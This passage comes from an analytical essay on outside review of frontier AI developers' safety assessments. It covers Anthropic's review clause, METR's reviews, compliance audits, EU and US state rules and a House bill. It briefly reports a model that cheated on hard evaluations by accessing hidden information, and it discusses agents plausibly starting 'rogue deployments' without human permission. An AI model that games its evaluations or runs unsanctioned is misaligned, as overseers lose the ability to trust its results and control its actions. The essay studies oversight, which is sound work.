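# Third-party review of AI developers' safety assessments and the duty to respond

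## What is reviewed, by whom, and what counts as an answer

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write their own assessments of how dangerous those models are. In a third-party review, people from outside the company check such an assessment and usually publish their criticism of it. An early example of this recent practice is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated one kind of risk from its own systems, with an outside review attached. A year later, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed an accord at the White House committing them to external auditors. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see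 and what the public learns. In the reviews published so far, the developer could answer its critics or ignore them. A duty to respond would oblige it to give a reasoned answer by a deadline, though not necessarily to accept any of the criticism.

Few organisations can do this work. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit founded in 2022 by Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluator at Anthropic, with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio in the lowest and METR alone in the highest; the company also works with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic has also published internal reviews. Two of its staff wrote one in 2025, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

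### The documents

What an outsider can check depends on what the developer has claimed, and developers claim different things in different documents.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy for finding and managing severe risks. It applies to the whole company and consists largely of promises about which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for, what thresholds it will set for the results, and what it will do when a result crosses one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an example.

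The other documents are *safety assessments*, in which a developer states how risky its models are and why. A *system card* is published with a new model and describes the tests the developer ran on that model and the safeguards it put in place. Most of its claims have the form "we ran this test and got this result". A *risk report* is published on a regular schedule (every three to six months at Anthropic) and covers all the developer's deployed models together. In it, the developer states an overall level of risk and argues that the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. Its chapter on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their makers did not intend, has eight numbered claims, two of them split into four sub-claims each, followed by a list of limitations. The numbering lets a reviewer point to the exact claim that fails.

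A *safety case* is the most demanding of these documents. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an argument, set out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. It has four parts, and their sketch of one for an AI model shows what goes into each:

- The objective is a limit on risk. In the sketch, the developer must show that the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million a year.
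- The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm, broken down into particular capabilities that it does not have.
- The evidence includes test results, reports from outside attackers and forecasts of how far later improvements could take the model.
- The scope fixes the conditions, such as who has access and how much improvement the developer has allowed for. Once the model outgrows that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

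Anyone reading a safety case should presume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners in industries with a longer history of safety cases mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics say safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review.

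Following a framework does not amount to making a safety case, because a developer can keep every commitment in it and still run an unacceptable risk if it set the wrong thresholds. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a safety case to justify the framework too.

### Four kinds of checking

People use "audit", "evaluation" and "review" loosely for at least four activities. In an *external review*, outsiders criticise the evidence and reasoning in the developer's own assessment. In an *independent assessment*, they judge the risk themselves, using evidence they choose or gather. In a *compliance review*, they check whether the developer followed its own framework. In *model testing*, they test a model and report how it behaved.

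METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) distinguishes between reviewing a developer's assessment and conducting a holistic third-party assessment. METR criticised the evidence and arguments Anthropic had presented, whereas in a holistic assessment it would have built its own case for risk or safety. It did so the following year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), testing the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and collecting non-public information from all four companies. The report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR made its own argument for this conclusion, in terms of means, motive and opportunity.

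Anthropic's framework provides for a roughly annual outside review of its compliance, which covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes". The company's check of its own compliance gives an idea of what such a review might find. In the October 2024 entry of its policy log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, the techniques that testers use to draw out everything a model can do. The delay hardly matters, but poor elicitation might, because it makes a model look safer than it is, although Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial shortfall to be low.

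Model testers can report facts about a model without making the further argument about what those facts imply for the risk of using it. For example, Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on hard evaluations by accessing hidden information.

The developers' industry body cuts the field another way. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmatory from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders work within the developer's approach: they rerun its tests, examine whether its methods measure what they should, or trace the reasoning from results to conclusion. In a robustness assessment they apply different methods of their own choosing, including attempts to break the safeguards. (A third function, supplementation, means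 lending the developer expertise or extra hands, and is not really a check.)

External review is confirmatory, while independent assessment relies on robustness work. Model testing can be either, depending on who chose the test. The Forum's account does not cover regulatory compliance assessments. In my view, the practical difference between the two types is where they start, and a confirmatory reviewer starts from the developer's list of dangers. A good reviewer will notice dangers missing from the list but will have no measurements of them.

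### One claim under all four

Suppose a developer writes in a risk report that "this model cannot help a novice build a weapon". The developer's evidence is that the model scored low on a quiz about pathogens, has a high refusal rate, and has had no reported misuse.

An external reviewer starts from those three pieces of evidence. The reviewer asks whether the quiz measures the ability to help build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology, and whether a "novice" is someone with no science at all or someone with an undergraduate degree in it. Refusals show at most that the model will not help when a user asks plainly, which is weaker than "cannot". The developer may also be treating a lack of reported misuse as evidence that there was none. The reviewer could well conclude that the claim may be true but the developer has not shown it.

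An independent assessor can make her own estimate of the risk without relying on the quiz. She might list possible routes to a weapon herself, have novices attempt harmless stand-in laboratory tasks with and without the model, and test the safeguards.

A compliance reviewer checks whether the developer did what its framework promised. If the developer promised to run a particular test before release and have a named officer sign the result, the reviewer looks for the date, the log and the signature. The reviewer does not assess whether the test is any good, so the outcome of the review doesn't show whether the developer's safety claim is true.

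A model tester gets access to the model, perhaps to a version with fewer safeguards, and tries to extract help from it. One clear success refutes the claim that the model cannot give that help, but even a hundred failures don't prove the claim, because someone who tries harder might succeed.

In practice, too, a reviewer can judge the evidence and the conclusion differently. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research, it found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests.

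### Why a developer's own word is not enough

Self-assessment can be unreliable even when developers act in good faith, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find that it is. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this bias can lead authors to pick the data that support them and dismiss the rest, argue in circles, or assume that attackers will miss simple tricks. Developers also overlook problems. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter against misuse) that the company had not noticed earlier, according to a security-focused reading by ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

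Commercial pressure has the same effect. Anthropic concedes in its framework that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Under the same framework, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide both whether a risk report is adequate and whether to deploy. The chief executive, who is responsible for the company's revenue, therefore helps decide how much risk is acceptable.

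Outsiders never see some of the evidence. The developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and may withhold material from the public version through *redactions*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls risk reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

An outsider with no stake in the conclusion is better placed to spot a weak inference, and one who has read the redacted passages can tell the public whether they matter. A reviewer's questions can also lead a developer to correct factual errors. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its models' written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

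But that correction depended on Anthropic looking honestly. METR acknowledged that it had to take many claims on good faith and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The Forum also points out that documents describe how a safeguard's designers intended it to work, not how it actually runs. A reviewer who had only the documents would probably have missed the eleven-month gap too.

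Outside reviewers also face pressures. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, but that companies give it access and free use of their models. In its assessment of the four companies, METR said its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement calls, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work and the two already run a joint business group.

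Third-party review is limited most by the state of the science. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that can be cleanly verified or falsified, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A reviewer can say that the evidence does not settle a question, but review alone will not produce the missing evidence.

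### Five grades of reply

A *finding* is a single criticism or recommendation that the developer can answer separately. Replies fall into five grades, based on what the public can see.

1. **Silence.** The developer says nothing in public about the finding. A private conversation with the reviewer still counts as silence, because nobody else can tell that it took place.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The developer confirms that the review exists, thanks the reviewer or publishes the review beside its own report, without taking up the content.
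3. **A general statement.** The developer responds to the review as a whole. After METR reported in November 2026 on the pace of Anthropic's progress, the co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. On one point he went further: he accepted that heavy redaction made METR's work harder to check, and explained why Anthropic had redacted anyway. That part comes close to grade 4.
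4. **A reasoned answer to each finding.** The developer says whether it accepts, partly accepts or rejects each one, and why, in enough detail that the reviewer could argue back. "We take this seriously" does not qualify. "We disagree, because the test you propose measures something else" does.
5. **A changed document or decision.** The developer alters its assessment, a safeguard or a release plan, and outsiders can connect the change to the finding. A promise to change something stays at a lower grade until the developer carries it out.

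Grade 5 is not always better than grade 4. A developer that rejects a finding with good reasons tells the public more than one that quietly edits a paragraph, and a duty to respond requires only the reasons. METR's 2025 review shows that the top grade can be unclear. An earlier draft had 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version had 3 and 9, so Anthropic clearly made changes, but the totals don't show what happened to each issue.

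Each finding is graded separately, and averaging the grades can mislead, because careful answers to nine minor points do not make up for silence on the one that could overturn the conclusion. Grading also requires a public finding. In its 2026 assessment, METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. If a company had done so, outsiders would have had nothing to ask about.

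## What company policies require of external review

Outsiders can publish findings only if someone gives them the chance to review. Apart from a few statutory duties, that chance depends on a *mandate*, a rule or agreement that sets the timing and scope of a review and the reviewer's powers. Developers have written most of these mandates for themselves. A detailed example is section 3.6 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026. Anthropic promises there to "work toward a practice" of comprehensive, public review of its risk reports. It calls this an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it, and its firm commitment is much narrower.

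### When Anthropic must commission a review

Anthropic is required to complete a full external review, with at least one reviewer, only when a risk report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did without much help from AI, and automated research could plausibly account for much of the doubling. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and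 a year at double the rate brings a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Anthropic's duty to commission a review depends on a measurement that the company has found hard to define. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), the test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The company reworded the test in April and again in July, when it added that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

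The review requirement also depends on only one kind of danger. The same policy has a separate threshold for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon. If a model crosses only that threshold, review is not compulsory, however much of the report Anthropic withholds.

A report is significantly redacted if its public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, leaving readers unable to judge meaningfully whether to agree with its conclusions. Any one of four parties can decide that a report meets this definition: the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic who can appoint some of its directors. At least 200 employees also receive the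 unredacted report and can object if the public version leaves out too much. The company, not the trust, decides whether a model is highly capable.

| | Readers can judge the conclusions from the public version | Significantly redacted |
|---|---|---|
| **No highly capable model** | Review optional | Review optional |
| **At least one highly capable model** | Review optional | Review compulsory |

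Exempting a highly capable model with a readable report makes some sense, because any expert can criticise the report unasked. But readers can't question the company, and METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its claim about training pressure in 2025. The exemption in the top right-hand cell is harder to defend, because the public cannot judge the report's conclusions and Anthropic need not let anyone else judge them either. A heavily redacted report on a model with dangerous biological abilities would fall into that cell if the model had not crossed the research threshold.

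Models released between risk reports can also go without external review. When one of them is significantly more capable than earlier models, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks, but it can do so in a system card, and the review clause covers only risk reports.

GovAI's analysis of version 3.0 lists the narrow trigger for external review among its main reservations. It says that without wider review, Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met the research-automation threshold. If the company treats the models covered by later reports as having crossed that threshold, whether those reports require external review will depend on redaction.

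Anthropic has commissioned more external review than its policy requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR has carried out several reviews of its risk reports over the past year. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, after a pilot review of the previous one. This voluntary review covers part of the biological gap. However, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, whereas the policy lets reviewers publish anything that is not confidential. A review on SecureBio's current terms would therefore not satisfy the policy's clause on compulsory review.

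### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Where the table marks external review as optional, the trust can require Anthropic to carry it out, for a whole risk report or for particular sections. Anthropic also needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, but only has to consult the board about it. The trust had neither power when GovAI was writing. Anthropic added both in version 3.2, at the end of April 2026, along with a requirement to brief the trust regularly.

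These powers partly answer the objection that the company assesses its own work, because people who don't run the company can now call for a second opinion. However, the trust can only approve or reject reviewers, not nominate better ones. A review that it requests may be "public or private", and the policy does not specify who chooses. If the review is private, the trustees may learn a great deal, but the public will have no findings to ask about.

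The trust appears not to have used this power so far. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not requested a review of the August 2026 report and thought it should at least do so next time. The trustees may have had good reasons, since METR and SecureBio were already working on Anthropic's assessments, but the safeguard still depends on the trustees' willingness to use it.

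### The review comes after the decision

Under Anthropic's policy, a risk report subject to compulsory review passes through these steps:

1. Staff assess the risks, draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. They usually ask trusted outsiders for comments too.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what it means for developing and deploying models.
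3. They promptly send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.
4. Within a week of that, Anthropic sends the report to the external reviewers.
5. The reviewers have 30 days from receipt to comment in public.

A reviewer who uses all the time allowed will publish 37 days after the board and the trust received the report, and even longer after the executives' decision. The report can describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before the report was published. If Anthropic publishes the report on the day it informs the board, the public could be reading a review of the company as it was 67 days earlier.

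Because of this order, a review can't inform the executives' original decision, although it might persuade them to reverse it. It is more likely to affect the next report, which is due three to six months after the last. Even at the shorter interval, the company would have about seven weeks to use the criticism.

An external review could arrive before the final approval in one case. Anthropic may concede that the industry is imposing a high level of risk but argue that its own models add little to it. When this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. They could wait for the external review first, but the policy does not require them to, nor does it require the company to delay publishing the report.

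Outsiders' comments on a draft come early enough to change the decision, but they are informal and Anthropic does not have to publish them. Anthropic says it will try to work toward finishing the external review before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may require this later. That would help the directors and trustees, but the executives could already have made the decision by then.

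*Embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's, might solve more of the problem. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators can watch how models develop during training and follow decisions about deploying them. Evaluators who learn of a pending decision can object before it is final. But this arrangement came after version 3.4 and is based on separate announcements, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

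### Eight questions for the reviewer

A full review under Anthropic's policy must cover four questions about the substance of the report:

- Does it contain enough information to assess the risks it identifies?
- How strong are its reasoning and analysis?
- Does the reviewer disagree with any key claim, and why?
- What would reduce the risks further?

Four more concern what Anthropic has withheld from the public, and the reviewer must answer them without giving away the hidden content:

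- What is the general nature and extent of the redactions?
- Does the reviewer accept the reasons that Anthropic has stated for them?
- Do they strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Are any of them material to the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

The last question is probably the most useful to an outside reader. If a reviewer thinks a safeguard is weaker than Anthropic claims, but the evidence is in a passage redacted from the public version, the reviewer can at least say that the redaction is relevant to the disagreement. Readers then know not to take the public argument at face value.

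The list does not include whether the company acted on the previous review. Reviewers may raise that anyway, but they can complete the list without considering how the company responded. Anthropic may also divide a report among reviewers by subject, as long as at least one of them sees each section. That makes sense for biology and computer security, but it could mean that no reviewer sees the whole argument, even though the policy says reviewers will comment on the overall level of risk.

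### No duty to answer

Anthropic's policy does not require the company to respond to a review. The company expects to "invest some time" in answering reviewers' follow-up questions, but once they have published, it can accept their findings, reject them or say nothing. Each new risk report must discuss changes to the company's safeguards, certain past decisions to deploy models internally, and any goals the company missed in its safety roadmap, but it need not discuss what reviewers said about the last report.

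Anthropic promises its own staff more follow-up than it promises external reviewers. If an employee reports a possible breach of the policy, even anonymously, the company promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings. The board gets an update on such reports every quarter. This procedure shows that Anthropic can write a duty to follow up, but it covers only breaches, so it would not extend to a disagreement about, say, whether a test measures the right thing.

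The omission also weakens the yearly compliance review. If the company ignored every finding in an external review, the compliance reviewer would have no violation to report.

### What the other large developers have promised

Among the other developers, the broadest promise of external review is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Its signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

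Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, whereas Anthropic's review clause has an outside reviewer criticise the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company could satisfy its auditor with controls that work as intended but target the wrong dangers, though a good auditor would presumably notice this.

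Under the accord, as Business Standard describes it, the board committee receives the external auditor's reports and is responsible for ensuring that the company fixes the problems they identify. Anthropic's policy does not assign anyone that responsibility for an external review. However, the committee could fulfil this duty without any public explanation of the problems or the fixes. The accord is also voluntary and sets up no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits.

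Microsoft and Amazon are not on Mascellino's list, but both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that these commitments include reviews of internal accountability and governance. However, a company reviewing its own governance is a weaker check than an outsider reviewing its claims.

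Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by May 2025. Homewood and colleagues named two, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, that had committed to outside reviews of compliance. They also reported that OpenAI had committed to third-party audits of its security controls. Such audits can show whether a company protects its models from theft, but not whether it has judged the models' dangers correctly.

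### Compliance reviews: three levels of ambition

Compliance is easier to check than risk, and companies in finance, aviation and nuclear power have long experience with compliance checks. Homewood and colleagues set out three packages, summarised below, that a developer could adopt. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
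|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and domain experts |
| **Evidence** | Documents on how the company means to govern itself | Also process records and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| **Method** | Grade the framework as written | Translate it into a few specific controls | Translate it into a full set of controls |
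| **Disclosure** | Say that a review took place | Publish the overall result and give key stakeholders a private summary | Publish a summary and give key stakeholders the details privately |
| **If the company falls short** | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until key areas comply |
| **Timing** | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

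The result of a review depends heavily on whether the reviewer grades a developer's promises as written or tests its *controls*, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that modify risk. If a developer has promised to keep its safety case accurate after it releases a model, a reviewer who grades that promise as written has to decide what "accurate" means. In a worked example from Homewood and colleagues, the company turns the promise into five controls, including two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls and can mark each one yes or no.

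Anthropic's policy shows why this translation matters. A reviewer can check from dated emails whether reviewers received a report within one week of the board. But Anthropic says only that it will "aim to minimize redactions", which is compatible with almost any amount of redaction. A company with a vague enough framework can pass without having done much. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews may then become box-ticking, and suggest that reviewers list the commitments too vague to test.

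Anthropic's commitment to a compliance review every year or so matches the two stronger packages on timing but leaves the other five rows open. The company does not say what kind of firm will conduct the review, what evidence the firm will see, how it will grade the commitments, what the public will learn, or what happens if the company fails the review. A minimalist review repeated annually would meet the commitment.

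Homewood and colleagues think better reviews would probably make companies follow their frameworks more closely, but their evidence comes from other settings, such as research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. They warn that reviewers may be lenient to keep large clients, and that staff may hide problems because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on a model's release. They also see a security risk in giving reviewers access. One study found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020.

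Even the comprehensive package that Homewood and colleagues suggest does not require the company to reply publicly. They consider publishing a detailed report with the company's planned follow-up actions, which would come close to a public reply, but their package gives the detailed results only to key stakeholders. A company that adopted it would have to delay certain actions until it complied in key areas, but the public might never learn which criticisms the company had rejected or why.

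### The case for voluntary mandates

The best argument for letting developers write their own rules at this stage is that nobody yet knows what good rules would be, and a company can correct its policy quickly. Anthropic gave the trust its review powers about two months after publishing version 3.0, much faster than most legislatures could have acted. Voluntary rules can also help create the reviewers that a later law would need. GovAI researchers suggested Anthropic could show demand by committing to work with new review organisations. Since then, Anthropic and Accenture have each said they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity.

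Reviews may also be useful to a developer's competitors. Homewood and colleagues point out that some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. Credible evidence that a rival is keeping its commitments could make such a company less inclined to relax its own safeguards.

Researchers at GovAI first reacted badly to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. They later viewed the change favourably on balance, because they prefer a policy that is honest about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. The same reasoning favours a modest review clause that Anthropic follows over a sweeping one that it abandons. However, the researchers worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency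 measures.

Voluntary rules are attractive because they can be changed quickly, but this also makes them fragile. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the whole policy depends on trust in Anthropic, because the company can change the contents at any time. To make a change, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose it, the board must approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. This procedure would make it embarrassing for Anthropic to narrow the review clause just before an unwelcome review was due, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust could not veto the change.

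Anthropic also treats voluntary review as an interim arrangement. Its policy says that third parties should ultimately determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation along these lines on 30 November 2026. Under his proposal, developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and regulators could block it. At Anthropic, the published review still comes after Amodei has made the decision.

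## What laws and official codes require

Laws can require a developer to tell the public whether outsiders took part in its safety work, to have an outside review, or to respond to what the reviewers found. A developer that used no outsiders can meet the first duty by saying so. By December 2026, California and New York had enacted only this duty to disclose, and Illinois had enacted a duty to have an annual audit, starting in 2028. The European Union's code of practice requires the companies that signed it to have outside testing, with two exceptions. The clearest duty to respond to reviewers is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law. Most of the response would stay private.

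### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce its risks, but does not require anyone from outside the company to take part.

That requirement comes from the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025 as one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. A company that hasn't signed must comply with the Act by other means and demonstrate this to the AI Office, the part of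 the Commission that supervises these models.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, on top of the company's own tests. The chapter allows two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, such as one that has already completed the full assessment.
- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

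The second exception is hard to avoid while so few organisations can do the work, but it also gives a company that doesn't want evaluators a fairly easy way to go without them. The code also requires evaluators only to test the model, not to criticise the company's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The company sets out that argument in a Model Report, which the AI Office should normally have by the time the model goes on the market. The Model Report must include any available reports from the outside evaluators and explain why the company chose those evaluators. If the company used no outside evaluators, it must show which exception applied. The company has to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

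After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days except for exceptional reasons, such as a finding whose publication would increase the danger.

The code doesn't require a company to reply to an evaluator, but the company must answer the Commission, which can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, possibly with access to source code. Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluator's criticism reaches the AI Office in a Model Report,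 the office can therefore require the company to answer it. But the office doesn't have to do so, and the public may never see the exchange.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect in January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the two laws very similar in scope and substance. Both require large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

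SB 53 does not require an outside review. It requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. A developer may lawfully report that it used no outside evaluators, but this might embarrass it if its competitors all did, which is presumably why the law requires the disclosure.

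A company's duty to comply with its own framework may matter more. If a company promises an external review in that framework, the promise becomes legally binding, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic published a separate framework for the California law in December 2025, so the review clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't necessarily enforceable.

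### The audit clauses that fell out

Both states considered mandatory audits. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required annual third-party audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of how people use them. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, introduced SB 53 the next year. The July 2025 version would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the clause before passing the bill in September.

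New York's bill also began with an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the requirement's removal to months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence". Governor Kathy Hochul justified the amendments as a whole by saying that building on California's law would give leading technology states a common standard.

People who want mandatory audits argue that companies can't reliably police themselves, and that models get harder to oversee as they become more powerful. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants audits for all frontier developers, makes the second point in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

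Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the panel covered by Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that conflicting state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. That objection is weaker against an audit clause that covers only the largest developers. Another objection is that the field lacks settled methods, as Anthropic and Cotra both point out. But a 2030 start would have left more than four years to develop some, so the lack of methods was a better reason to delay the clause than to delete it.

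### Illinois

Illinois kept the audit clause in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act closely follows the California and New York laws but also requires large developers to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

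The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that the bill survived fierce lobbying by the technology industry, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. Audits would have been less of a burden for these two companies than for most, because they already worked with outside evaluators, though that may not have been why they stayed out.

The audit is a compliance review, so it will be easiest for companies that promised little. Cooley (2026), another law firm, still sees a significant change, because companies will have to demonstrate that their risk processes work as intended instead of only documenting them. The audit would therefore catch a company that describes a monitoring system but has never used it.

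Only one state imposes the duty, but it could affect the whole industry. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three state laws already amount to a national framework in practice. A company preparing for its first Illinois audit should check the act itself for the auditor's rights of access and for any duty to publish or answer the results.

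### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. The July text divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tier below.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier** | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
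| **Large** | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| **Very large** | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed body assess its safety continuously |

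A developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier, so a company that spent $20 billion on research and sold almost nothing would face neither kind of review. The bill lets the government raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though officials must consider advances in efficiency. If companies learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall below the thresholds.

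Large developers' annual audits resemble the one in Illinois. The auditor would report on whether the company had substantially complied with its framework, describe material deviations, assess internal controls and recommend improvements. The company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, but it would not have to respond to the recommendations.

### Licensed verifiers

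For very large developers, the bill adds *independent verification organizations*, or IVOs. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license them. An applicant would submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks and methods it would use
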